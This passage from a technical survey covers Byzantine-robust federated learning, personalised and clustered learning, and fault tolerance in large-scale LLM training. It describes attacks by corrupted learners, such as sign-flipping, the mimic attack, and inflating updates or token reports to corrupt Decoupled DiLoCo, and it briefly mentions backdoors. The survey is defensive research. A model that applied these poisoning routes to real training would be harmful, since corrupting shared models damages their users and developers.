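Earlier theorems mostly used G alone. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, proved that the error must be at least proportional to the corrupted fraction times G². Allouah and colleagues point out that a fixed G fails even in simple regression. If a model has one parameter, θ, and two honest learners have gradients θ and 0, the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is θ²/4. This grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G is large enough. The new definition describes this case exactly, with G = 0 and B² = 1.

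Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee any limit on the error once the corrupted fraction f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). They call this fraction the breakdown point. Below it, the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than

(1/8μ) × fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The error is the difference between the honest learners' average loss and the lowest value it could have had. The number μ describes how sharply that loss rises around its minimum. For n = 100 learners and μ = G = 1, the theorem gives the following limits:

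| B² | Breakdown point | Most corrupted learners below it | Smallest possible guaranteed error with f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 25% | 24 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 11.1% | 11 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 10% | 9 | No guarantee possible |

With ten corrupted learners, raising B² from 0 to 2 increases the minimum error by only a third, but raising it from 7 to 8 removes the guarantee. A system may therefore seem to tolerate increasing specialisation until it is close to the breakdown point.

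The proof uses two scenarios that look identical to the server, as in the example with three private numbers. It divides the learners into three groups:

- The first f learners have steep losses with their minimum at a point z.
- The middle n − 2f learners have shallow losses with their minimum at 0.
- The last f learners have steep losses with their minimum at 0.

In one scenario the last group is corrupted, and in the other the first group is. Every learner sends the same messages in both.

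Suppose there are ten learners, one of them corrupted, and the middle eight have losses one hundredth as steep as those of the first and last. If the last learner is corrupted, the best model for the nine honest learners lies 93 per cent of the way from 0 to z, because the first learner's loss is much steeper than the middle eight's. If the first learner is corrupted, the best model is 0. The server has to choose one model for both cases. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the middle losses can be as shallow and z as far away as we like, so the error has no limit.

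In this construction, one honest learner has strong evidence about something and the others have almost none. A specialist in a shared model can easily be in that position.

### Tests of the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues tested a regression task with seven honest learners and three corrupted ones. They made the honest data as different as possible by giving each honest learner a single data point. The server mixed similar updates and then took a trimmed mean. Training succeeded against four known attacks, although the corrupted learners slowed it down. Earlier theory could not explain this success, because no fixed G applies to regression. The test shows that robust aggregation can work even when the honest learners' data are very different, although an untested attack might have succeeded.

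In another experiment, ten honest learners, each with images of only one digit, trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The corrupted learners reversed the signs of their gradients. All four robust rules that Allouah and colleagues tried failed once more than a quarter of the learners were corrupted, which means four corrupted learners alongside the ten honest ones. The older limit of one half would have allowed up to nine.

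In the experiment, learners with narrow data lost protection well before the corrupted learners reached a majority. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the experiment doesn't establish that B² had this value, since the rules could have failed for other reasons.

Robust rules can also harm specialists when no learner is corrupted. Suppose 101 honest learners hold either −1 or +1, in nearly equal numbers. The average is close to 0, but the median is −1 or +1, so it ignores almost half the learners. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem when they trained 20 honest learners on digits. Some digits were more common than others, and they were unevenly distributed among the learners. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, while taking the median of each parameter reached 80.4 per cent, because the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

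They also designed the mimic attack, which exploits this weakness. All the corrupted learners copy the updates of one honest learner. Because the copied updates are ones an honest learner really sent, a rule that discards abnormal updates has nothing to remove. The copied learner gains too much influence at the expense of the others.

### Making honest updates more alike

Karimireddy and colleagues address this with bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. An average of several honest updates is usually closer to the overall honest average than a single honest update is. With buckets of size s, the variance between honest buckets falls by a factor of s.

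The disadvantage is that one corrupted update corrupts its whole bucket. Suppose 5 of 25 learners are corrupted. With buckets of two, up to 5 of the 13 buckets contain a corrupted update, so the corrupted share can rise from 20 to 38 per cent. With buckets of three, up to 5 of the 9 buckets are corrupted, so corrupted buckets may outnumber honest ones.

The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, before and after bucketing in pairs. The first two columns come from the 20 honest learners with uneven data. The other two come from a separate test in which 5 of 25 learners used the mimic attack and the honest learners had different data. Krum selects the single update that is closest to its nearest neighbours. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

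| Rule | No corrupted learners | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Bucketing helped every robust rule, but Krum remained far behind. Plain averaging did well because a mimic sends only moderate values. A corrupted learner that sent an enormous value would ruin the average, so these results are not a reason to give up robust rules.

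In their tests, Allouah and colleagues used nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it and then applies a robust rule. They describe its effect with a number κ, which compares the squared error of a rule's output with the variance of the honest updates. When the rule is the median of each parameter, κ shrinks in proportion to the share of corrupted learners only if the updates are mixed first, so with mixing the guarantee improves correspondingly as that share falls.

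Allouah and colleagues' training method works if κB² is less than 1. The smallest κ that any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for f = 10 corrupted learners out of n = 100. B² must then be less than 8, which matches the limit in the table of breakdown points. They knew of no rule that reaches this κ exactly. Mixing comes within a constant factor of it, so its error has the best possible order of magnitude, but its guarantee covers a smaller share of corrupted learners than the smallest κ would allow.

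A larger model can also reduce the differences between honest learners. If it has enough parameters to fit every honest learner's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the same point, so G is zero and the minimum error disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum if B² is small enough for the corrupted share. The honest updates become more alike as training proceeds, which makes an attack easier to distinguish from them.

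This can be true even if, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, more parameters give a poisoner more room to hide. The honest updates to a large model can be widely scattered early in training and match closely near the end. Karimireddy and colleagues also studied only overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave intact.

### More training and more data

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the final error into two parts. The optimisation error shrinks as the learners compute more gradients, while the Byzantine error, which corrupted learners cause, remains however long training lasts. Measured by the length of the remaining gradient, the Byzantine error is at least proportional to √δ × ζ, where δ is the corrupted share and ζ, like G, is a limit on disagreement. Quadrupling the corrupted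 share therefore doubles the lower bound.

Corruption also reduces the benefit of adding learners. Each gradient is noisy because a learner computes it from a sample of its data. With only honest learners, averaging over more of them cancels more of the noise, so each one has to compute fewer gradients. Shi and colleagues proved that the number of gradient computations needed because of noise grows in proportion to

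ρδ + 1/((1 − δ)n),

where ρ measures the weakness of the robust rule. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Suppose ρ is 1. With no corrupted learners, going from 100 to 1,000 learners reduces the sum by 90 per cent, from 0.01 to 0.001. If a tenth of the learners are corrupted, it falls by only 9 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.101.

Shi and colleagues also give a method that matches these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for the non-convex losses typical of neural networks. Much better results would therefore require different assumptions. One candidate for change is their assumption that disagreement stays within a single fixed limit, ζ, because limits of this kind fail in simple regression.

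Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, do not assume fixed values of G and B. They calculate how the disagreement changes during training when honest learners draw τ fresh samples in every round. In linear regression, it has three sources:

- The honest learners may have different true models, meaning different relationships between inputs and outputs.
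- The outputs contain noise, whose effect shrinks roughly as 1/τ.
- Each learner sees only a sample of the possible inputs. This produces a disagreement that grows with the average gradient, as B² does, and also shrinks roughly as 1/τ.

More data can therefore replace the condition that κB² be less than 1. For example, if ten times as many samples reduced B² from 8 to 0.8, the breakdown point in Allouah and colleagues' theorem would rise from 10 to about 36 per cent. The corrupted learners must still be a minority, and more data does not remove the differences between the honest learners' true models. Robust aggregation increases the error from those differences by an amount proportional to κ.

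This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues, which covers every problem with a given G and B. Toso and colleagues consider a narrower class of problems. In their linear analysis, the inputs vary by the same amount in every direction for every honest learner, and in their nonlinear analysis, all honest learners draw inputs from the same distribution. With unlimited data, the linear learners' gradients would differ only by constants, so B would be zero.

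Learners that specialise in different kinds of input, such as the ones with one digit each, do not fit these assumptions. Their gradients can differ because their data differ, and collecting more images of the same digit for each learner would not remove this difference. Toso and colleagues also leave open what happens when learners reuse a fixed dataset, take several training steps between messages, or take part in only some rounds, all of which are common in federated learning.

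### What the theorems assume

These theorems assume that corrupted learners can send anything and coordinate with one another, but that only a limited number of learners are corrupted. A common-cause failure, such as a flaw in shared software, can corrupt more learners than that limit at the same time.

Most of the proofs also assume a trustworthy server and messages that arrive on time. Under these conditions a crash fault is easy to handle, because the server can detect the missing message and remove the learner. If every learner can communicate directly with every other and fewer than a third are corrupted, the learners can simulate such a server. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) extends the results on 2f-redundancy to more general networks without a server.

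The theorems' most important assumption for specialisation is that all the learners train one shared model. The lower bounds limit how well a single set of parameters can serve all the honest learners on average. Toso and colleagues note that when the learners' true models differ, a single model cannot fit them all even if no learner is corrupted. A system of specialists may not need a single model. If a fungus specialist and a bird specialist keep separate parameters and never combine their updates, a corrupted bird specialist cannot damage the fungus model through training, however different their data are. But the fungus specialist then learns nothing from the others, which is why many systems let learners share only part of what they have learned.

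## Theorems on how much a learner should rely on the others

In personalised federated learning, each learner keeps its own model but also uses information from the group. A weight λ, which can take any value from 0 to 1, sets how much the learner relies on that information. At λ = 0 each learner trains alone, and at λ = 1 all of them train one shared model. The lower λ is, the more each learner specialises in its own data.

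In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) worked out the best λ when some learners are corrupted. In their training method, each learner follows a mixture of gradients, with weight 1 − λ on its own and weight λ on a robust aggregate of everyone's. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simpler task, where each learner only has to estimate an average.

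### Deriving the best λ

Suppose there are n learners, of which f are corrupted. Each honest learner i has m samples from its own source and wants to know the source's true mean, μᵢ. The true means may differ, but every source has the same variance, σ². The average of the learner's own samples, ŷᵢ, has an expected squared error of σ²/m. The learner combines it with R, a robust aggregate of all the reported averages:

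estimate = (1 − λ)ŷᵢ + λR

Three things make this estimate wrong:

- The learner's own samples are noisy. With many honest learners, the noise mostly cancels out in R, so this part of the squared error is about (1 − λ)²σ²/m. It is the only part that pooling reduces.
- The honest learners' true means have an average, μ̄, that may differ from μᵢ. If dᵢ is the distance between μᵢ and μ̄, this part is λ²dᵢ².
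- Corrupted learners pull R away from the honest average. A robust rule limits the squared shift to κ times the variance of the honest reports. That variance comes from the sampling noise and from Δ², the variance of the true means, so this part is at most λ²κ(σ²/m + Δ²).

The total expected squared error is at most three times the sum of these parts. The factor of three does not affect which λ is best. The sum is smallest at

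λ* = (σ²/m) / [(1 + κ)σ²/m + dᵢ² + κΔ²].

The exact formula also multiplies σ²/m by 1 − 1/(n − f) in both places, which is 0.998 for 500 honest learners.

The numerator is the error of learning alone, so noisier or scarcer data raise λ*. A larger κ and greater differences between learners lower it. When κ = 0, the learner moves its own measurement towards the group average, much as the James–Stein rule does.

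### What the formula recommends

Suppose there are 500 honest learners, each with 20 samples with a standard deviation of 15, so σ²/m = 225/20 = 11.25. Suppose also that κ is 0.2, which is about the smallest value possible with 83 corrupted learners. If the true means have a standard deviation of 2, dᵢ² for a typical learner and Δ² are both about 4. Then λ* = 11.25/(13.5 + 4 + 0.8), or about 0.61.

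The last three columns of the table give the sum of the three parts for different values of λ.

| Standard deviation of true means | κ | Best λ | Learning alone | Best λ used | One shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 11.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 11.25 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 11.25 | 6.6 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 11.25 | 7.4 | 21.4 |

When the true means vary enough, one shared estimate is worse than learning alone, even without corruption. The best compromise between the two is still better than either.

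For a typical learner, corruption divides the best λ by 1 + κ. However noisy its own data are, a learner should never give the group a weight above 1/(1 + κ), which is 0.83 here. Lowering λ also limits the effect of corruption, because halving λ cuts the third part of the error to a quarter of its size.

The best λ also varies between learners in the same group. With κ = 0.2 and true means that vary with a standard deviation of 2, the best λ is 0.79 for a learner whose true mean equals the group's average and 0.22 for one whose true mean is 6 away from that average. But a learner does not know this distance, and Allouah and colleagues chose λ in hindsight. An unusual learner that used the typical value would rely too much on the group.

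For κ = 0.2, the factor of three makes the published guarantee too loose to prove that sharing beats learning alone. Simulations by Allouah and colleagues give better evidence. They used 600 learners, up to 150 of them corrupted, with the same 20 samples and standard deviation of 15. The corrupted learners reversed the signs of their reports, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. When 150 learners were corrupted and the true means had a standard deviation of 2, the best λ gave half the error of learning alone.

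The best λ in the simulations followed the formula's trends. It fell as the learners differed more or as more of them were corrupted, and it rose as the samples got noisier but never reached 1. The simulations used only one simple attack, so a lower λ might have been best against a better attack.

### When learning alone wins

For classifiers that sort examples into two classes, Allouah and colleagues derived a rougher formula, which leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

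λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²), with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

P measures how flexible the type of model is. A more flexible model needs more data, so √(P/m) represents the error from having only m local examples. Φ is an upper bound on how much any model's expected loss can differ between the learner's own data and the average honest learner's data. G is an upper bound on the disagreement between honest learners' gradients, as in the theorems on one shared model.

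By this formula, learning alone is best whenever Φ is larger than √(P/m). If P is 25 and Φ is 0.2, a learner with 100 examples should share, because √(25/100) is 0.5. A learner with 2,500 examples should train alone, because √(25/2,500) is 0.1. The number of corrupted learners does not affect this threshold, but corruption reduces how much a learner should share when Φ is below it.

In the mean-estimation formula, λ* is never exactly zero, because the penalty for sharing grows with λ² and is therefore almost nothing when λ is small. The bound for classifiers includes a penalty proportional to λ, so the value of λ that minimises it can be zero. Because this is an upper bound, a result of zero means that the theorem does not guarantee that sharing helps, although it still could.

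In the classification tests, 20 learners either recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or detected phishing websites. Each learner was trained and tested on its own mix of classes. On MNIST, with three or six corrupted learners and little local data, an intermediate λ gave the best accuracy. With nine corrupted learners, the shared model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent, and lowering λ helped considerably. In the phishing test, when each learner had more data, learning alone beat the shared model with fewer corrupted learners present.

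Learning alone can be hard to beat even when every learner is honest. Werner, He and colleagues (*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, 2023) divided 300 learners into four groups and rotated the MNIST digits by a different angle for each group. Learning alone reached 71.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.6 per cent for one shared model and between 52.1 and 62.0 per cent for three earlier personalised methods. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) also reports that most personalised methods fail to beat local training.

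The method of Allouah and colleagues also requires a lot of communication and computation. At every step, each learner sends its model to all the others, which each compute a gradient for it. With 600 learners, this takes about 360,000 gradients per step. *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics* (Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding method for networks without a server. Learners exchange models only with their neighbours, and a "stubbornness" setting, borrowed from a model of how people form opinions, keeps each learner close to its own data.

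In a sparse network where more than 10 per cent of learners were malicious, stubbornness improved accuracy by up to 78 per cent over standard distributed training. But the learners still take a weighted average of their neighbours' models, and the guarantee holds only if malicious learners send values within a fixed limit. Ballotta and colleagues suggest using the method as a first defence until slower security systems identify the attackers.

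### Sharing only with similar learners

With a single λ, a learner treats the rest of the group as one source of information. It could instead rely heavily on similar learners and ignore the others. In clustered learning, the system looks for clusters of learners with similar data and trains one model per cluster. Honest members of a cluster agree more closely, so a false update is easier to notice. But a cluster has fewer honest members to outvote the corrupted ones, and all the corrupted learners may join the same cluster.

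Suppose there are ten corrupted learners and 90 honest ones, 30 of each of three kinds. The true means of the three kinds are 0, 10 and 20, and σ²/m is again 11.25. The table compares ways of grouping the honest learners if all ten corrupted ones join the group in question. It uses the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), and leaves out the factor of three.

| Honest learners in the group | Corrupted share | κ | Best λ | Sum of the three parts |
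|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 10% | 0.125 | 0.13 | 9.8 |
| 30 of one kind | 25% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 15 of one kind | 40% | 2 | 0.33 | 7.8 |
| 10 of one kind | 50% | No limit | 0 | 11.25 |

Dividing the learners by kind removes their disagreement and more than halves the error. Dividing them further does not improve agreement, since learners of one kind already have the same true mean, and it leaves each cluster with fewer honest votes. The best degree of specialisation therefore lies between the extremes and depends on how many corrupted learners could gather in one cluster.

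Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019) proved an early theorem of this kind in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*. In their method, every learner trains a model alone, a server groups the models by similarity, and each group then trains together with a robust rule. If f learners are corrupted and a cluster has M honest members, the corrupted share of that cluster can be up to α = f/(M + f), which must stay below one half. The error is at most proportional to α + 1/√M, apart from logarithmic factors. Both terms rise as M falls, so a smaller cluster is less protected against corrupted learners and less accurate.

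Their server groups the learners once, before the joint training. Werner and colleagues show with small examples that some earlier clustering methods can make a mistake at the start and never correct it. In their own method, each learner compares gradients at every step and averages those close to its own. The squared error in estimating a cluster's average gradient is at most proportional to

σ²/M + σ³/D + βσD,

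where σ² is now the variance within a cluster, D is the distance between clusters and β is the corrupted share of all the learners. The first term is ordinary noise, the second comes from confusing one cluster with another, and the third comes from corruption.

A larger D makes the clusters easier to tell apart but also increases the corruption term. The method accepts gradients within a radius that grows with D, and a corrupted learner can do the most harm just inside that radius. The theorem also requires β to be small compared with the cluster's share of all learners, so rare specialists get the least protection. On the rotated digits, the method reached 75.4 per cent accuracy, 4.1 points better than learning alone. Training with the correct clusters known in advance reached 84.7 per cent, so the method lost most of the possible gain in finding the clusters.

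A cluster can be useful to most learners even if corrupted learners outnumber those of any single kind. Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025), in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied learners that each have one noisy measurement and belong to one of several equally common kinds. Their server discards isolated measurements, groups the rest, and sends out each group's median with a quality rating. The rating depends on whether the group has more members than expected, since a surplus suggests corruption. Each learner in effect gets its own λ, because it combines the median with its own measurement if the rating is good enough and uses only its own measurement otherwise.

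For example, suppose there are ten kinds, with a very large number of honest learners of each kind and twice that number of corrupted learners in total. The ratio of corrupted to honest learners is then 0.2. If the kinds are far enough apart, the average squared error with this method is at most about 0.2, compared with 1 for learning alone, and no method can guarantee less than about 0.04. The upper bound reaches 0.2 only when the kinds' means are more than about 20 standard deviations apart. The benefit is uneven because corrupted learners do the most harm by concentrating on a few kinds. Honest learners of those kinds gain almost nothing, while most others gain a lot.

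Clusters can also help robots learn to control their own movement. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, measured regret, which is how much worse a robot performs in total than it would with the best possible controller. Over a running time T, the part of the regret caused by noise grows as √(T/M), where M is again the number of honest members. The part caused by differences between cluster members grows in proportion to T. Running four times as long therefore doubles the first part and quadruples the second, so clusters of dissimilar robots suit short tasks better than long ones. In simulations where 10 to 30 per cent of the robots were corrupted, the honest robots kept improving.

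This theorem requires an honest majority in every cluster. Fallah and colleagues leave open what happens if corrupted robots lie about which cluster they belong to. By lying, an attacker could choose the smallest cluster. Their theorem also assumes that each cluster's initial model is reasonably close to the right one, as does the theorem in *EBS-CFL* (2025), which describes another clustered method.

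Choosing partners at random makes it harder for attackers to concentrate on one group. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each learner consults a new random sample of the others at every step. If the corrupted share of learners stays fixed, the sample size needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of learners to keep the number of corrupted members in every sample within a set limit. But a random sample contains learners of every kind, so its members agree less than those of a cluster.

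Crash faults can remove a cluster's protection against corruption. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that robust rules depend on who takes part in each round, and that some need a minimum number of participants. If ten honest learners drop out of a cluster with 15 honest and five corrupted learners, the cluster loses its honest majority. Losing ten honest learners would hardly matter in a group of several hundred.

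### Sharing only part of the model

Learners can also avoid the trade-off between agreement and votes by splitting the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), all the learners train a common representation, the part of the network that turns an input into useful features. Each learner then trains its own head, a final layer that turns those features into an answer. The server applies a robust rule only to updates to the representation, so every honest learner still counts as a voter. A corrupted learner can damage the shared features but cannot directly change another learner's head.

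If one representation suits every honest learner, giving each learner a personal head removes the lasting error that comes from fitting one model to learners with different true models. The remaining errors shrink with more training and data. The theorem also requires κ to be small and training to start near the right representation.

In one test, each learner had photographs from only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and five corrupted learners joined 50 honest ones in each round. Personal heads raised accuracy to about 88 per cent, 38 to 42 percentage points higher than one shared model. On handwritten characters grouped by writer, the gain was 19 to 22 points. Predictions of exam scores at 139 schools improved much less, with errors 3.5 to 17.7 per cent lower.

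The photograph test favours personal heads because each head only has to distinguish two classes, while the shared model has to distinguish ten. The test also used a single shared model as its baseline, which is easier to beat than models each learner trains alone when learners differ this much.

One representation may not suit every learner. Fallah and colleagues tested an earlier shared-representation method, which had no defence against corrupted learners, on their simulated robots. It worked well when the robots had a common structure, but its performance dropped sharply when they added a robot without it.

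## Training experiments in which machines fail

In the theorems on corrupted learners, a crash is easy to handle because the server can detect the missing message and continue with the remaining learners. Most software for training large language models cannot do this, so with enough machines it would spend more time recovering from crashes than training.

### Chips that work in step

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among several. Some chips hold the first layers, others hold the next, and several may share the arithmetic within a layer. A set of chips that holds the whole model is called a replica. A large training run has many replicas, each working through different data, and they combine their gradients after every step. No replica starts the next step until all have finished.

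This is extreme specialisation without spares. Each chip does a share of each step that no other chip does. Chips in other replicas hold the same parameters, but they can't replace a broken one, because every step needs every replica. One failed chip therefore stops all the others, as one absent worker stops the pin factory.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training. With 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent, for training. Restarts take longer in larger systems partly because the chips take longer to reconnect. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

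Meta restarts only the replica with the broken chip while the others continue. The returning replica loads the current model from its peers and contributes a gradient of zero until it catches up. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. The team checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

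Google's Decoupled DiLoCo makes learners more independent than they are in DiLoCo, the earlier method it builds on. Each learner is a group of chips with a full copy of the model. In DiLoCo, the learners train separately for a number of steps and then synchronise by averaging their updates, as in federated learning. This needs much less communication than conventional training, but the learners still wait for one another whenever they synchronise.

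Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this wait with the following procedure:

1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed.
2. The software divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one fragment per step, so each fragment has a turn every 24 steps.
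3. At a fragment's turn, a central program called the synchroniser waits for reports from a minimum number of learners. This minimum quorum was just one learner in most of the experiments.
4. If time allows, the synchroniser waits a little longer for other learners. This grace window delays nobody, because the learners continue training during the exchange.
5. The synchroniser collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time and gives each one a weight. Absent learners have a weight of zero.
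6. It merges the updates and sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since the fragment's last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A second was interrupted and processed 12 million in 12 steps, and a third lost half its chips and processed 12 million in 24 steps. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. The third learner has a lower weight than the second because each of its steps used less data.

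After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly old parameters and receives new fragments in the usual rotation. After a long interruption, it copies the whole model from a working learner, then applies the updates that arrived during the transfer.

### What the failure simulations found

Douillard and colleagues measured goodput, the share of available computing time spent on useful training. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and one with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. The table gives the simulated goodput.

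| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

An elastic system can continue without the broken chips, but it has to stop briefly to reorganise. Every chip stops if there is only one learner, but only a sixteenth of them stop if there are 16. As a rule of thumb, a system with M learners has about the same goodput as a single elastic learner with M times fewer chips. For example, 16 learners with a total of 2.4 million chips reach 86 per cent, while one learner with 150,000 chips reaches 88 per cent.

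The size of the reported gain in goodput depends on the baseline. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, compares 88 per cent goodput with 27 per cent for conventional training. That baseline has no elasticity, and an elastic system reached 58 per cent under the same conditions.

The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens to find out whether the failures harmed the finished model. The scores below are averages over several tests.

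| | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elastic learner, no failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| One elastic learner, failures as with 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Eight learners, no failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Eight learners, failures as with 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are below one point and have no consistent direction. Failures therefore delayed training in both systems without reducing quality, and the eight learners lost much less time.

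Sixteen learners gave the best goodput but a somewhat worse model. In tests of 2-billion-parameter models without failures, the average image score was 37.6 with eight learners and 33.6 with sixteen, while the text scores were almost equal. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this drop in quality. So far, the 86 per cent goodput and the evidence that quality does not suffer come from different set-ups.

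The grace window was also important. In a test with eight learners of different speeds, waiting for all eight gave 84 per cent goodput and an image score of 37.6. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 per cent but the image score fell to 25.7, because the synchroniser often merged an update from only one learner. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100 per cent and raised the score to 37.0.

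The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The team imitated a larger system by reducing the amount of data per step whenever simulated chips failed. In a separate demonstration, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The demonstration is good evidence that distant learners can train together, but not that a million-chip system would fail in the way the team simulated.

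In the simulation, chips fail at random at a fixed average rate. Goodput would fall further in a common-cause failure, such as a power cut or software bug that stopped several learners at once. The simulation also leaves out failures of the synchroniser, on which every learner depends. Google divides the synchroniser's work among several ordinary processors, which it considers very stable.

### When an update is wrong

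Eight interchangeable learners are enough to outvote a corrupted one, but Decoupled DiLoCo does not compare their updates to do this. For most of the model, the synchroniser averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the results. It does this because the learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average would shrink as more learners joined.

This rule limits how much one learner can change the direction of the merged update, but not how much it can increase the length. If eight updates have equal weight, and seven have a length of 1 while the eighth has a length of 1,000, the merged update has a length of about 126. For the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers, the synchroniser uses a plain weighted average, a kind of rule that Blanchard and colleagues showed cannot tolerate even one corrupted learner.

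The merging weights don't prevent this corruption either, because they depend on what each learner reports about itself. A corrupted learner could report more tokens than it had processed. With a quorum of one, it could supply the whole update if the other learners missed the grace window. The learners would then overwrite their own fragments with the result, and after 24 steps the corruption could have reached every fragment of every copy. The method confines a crash to one learner, but not corruption. This conclusion follows from the published merging rule and wasn't tested, since the team's experiments only removed or slowed chips.

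Faulty hardware can corrupt training without any attacker. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, such corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues now look for faulty machines by running identical training on many of them and comparing the results, which is a form of outvoting.

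According to *TrainSDC* (2026), Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks. *TrainSDC* also reports that the size of the first error is a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during the training of small language models. Most flips hardly affected the final loss, but every affected run ended with different parameters from a fault-free run. The worst faults occurred during gradient calculation. The overall size of the gradient is normally about 2, but in some runs it rose above 100 or even to 10¹⁹. Recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious largely repaired the damage. The experiments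 had far more faults than real systems do, and they used only one GPU, so they do not measure how corruption spreads between learners.

### Training on other people's machines

Some projects train models over the internet on machines that belong to many different people. These projects have to cope with participants who often leave and who may cheat to save computing time, especially if they earn rewards for taking part.

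*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Outsiders' machines downloaded the model and ran it to generate attempts, but only a trusted cluster could update its parameters. Generating the attempts took about four and a half times as much computation as training on them, so the outsiders' machines did most of the computation.

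Each machine sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and a coordinating program drops any machine that misses too many. To prevent cheating, each machine must also submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations. A trusted checker repeats the calculations on the finished text, up to 100 times faster than the machine produced it, and compares the results with the record. Other checks detect machines that stop early or choose easy problems. If a submission fails, the system rejects it, penalises the machine and removes it from the run.

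This defence works even if most participants are dishonest, because it recomputes work instead of relying on agreement. However, it needs trusted checkers and a trusted training cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues also acknowledge that the coordinating program could be a single point of failure.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run in which anyone with suitable hardware could help train the model itself, which had 72 billion parameters. Each participant held a full copy, trained for 30 steps at a time and then sent a compressed update. At least 70 took part over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active at any one time and 16.9 contributed to each merged update, so there were usually spares to replace those who left. When participation fell, the team had to extend the training schedule.

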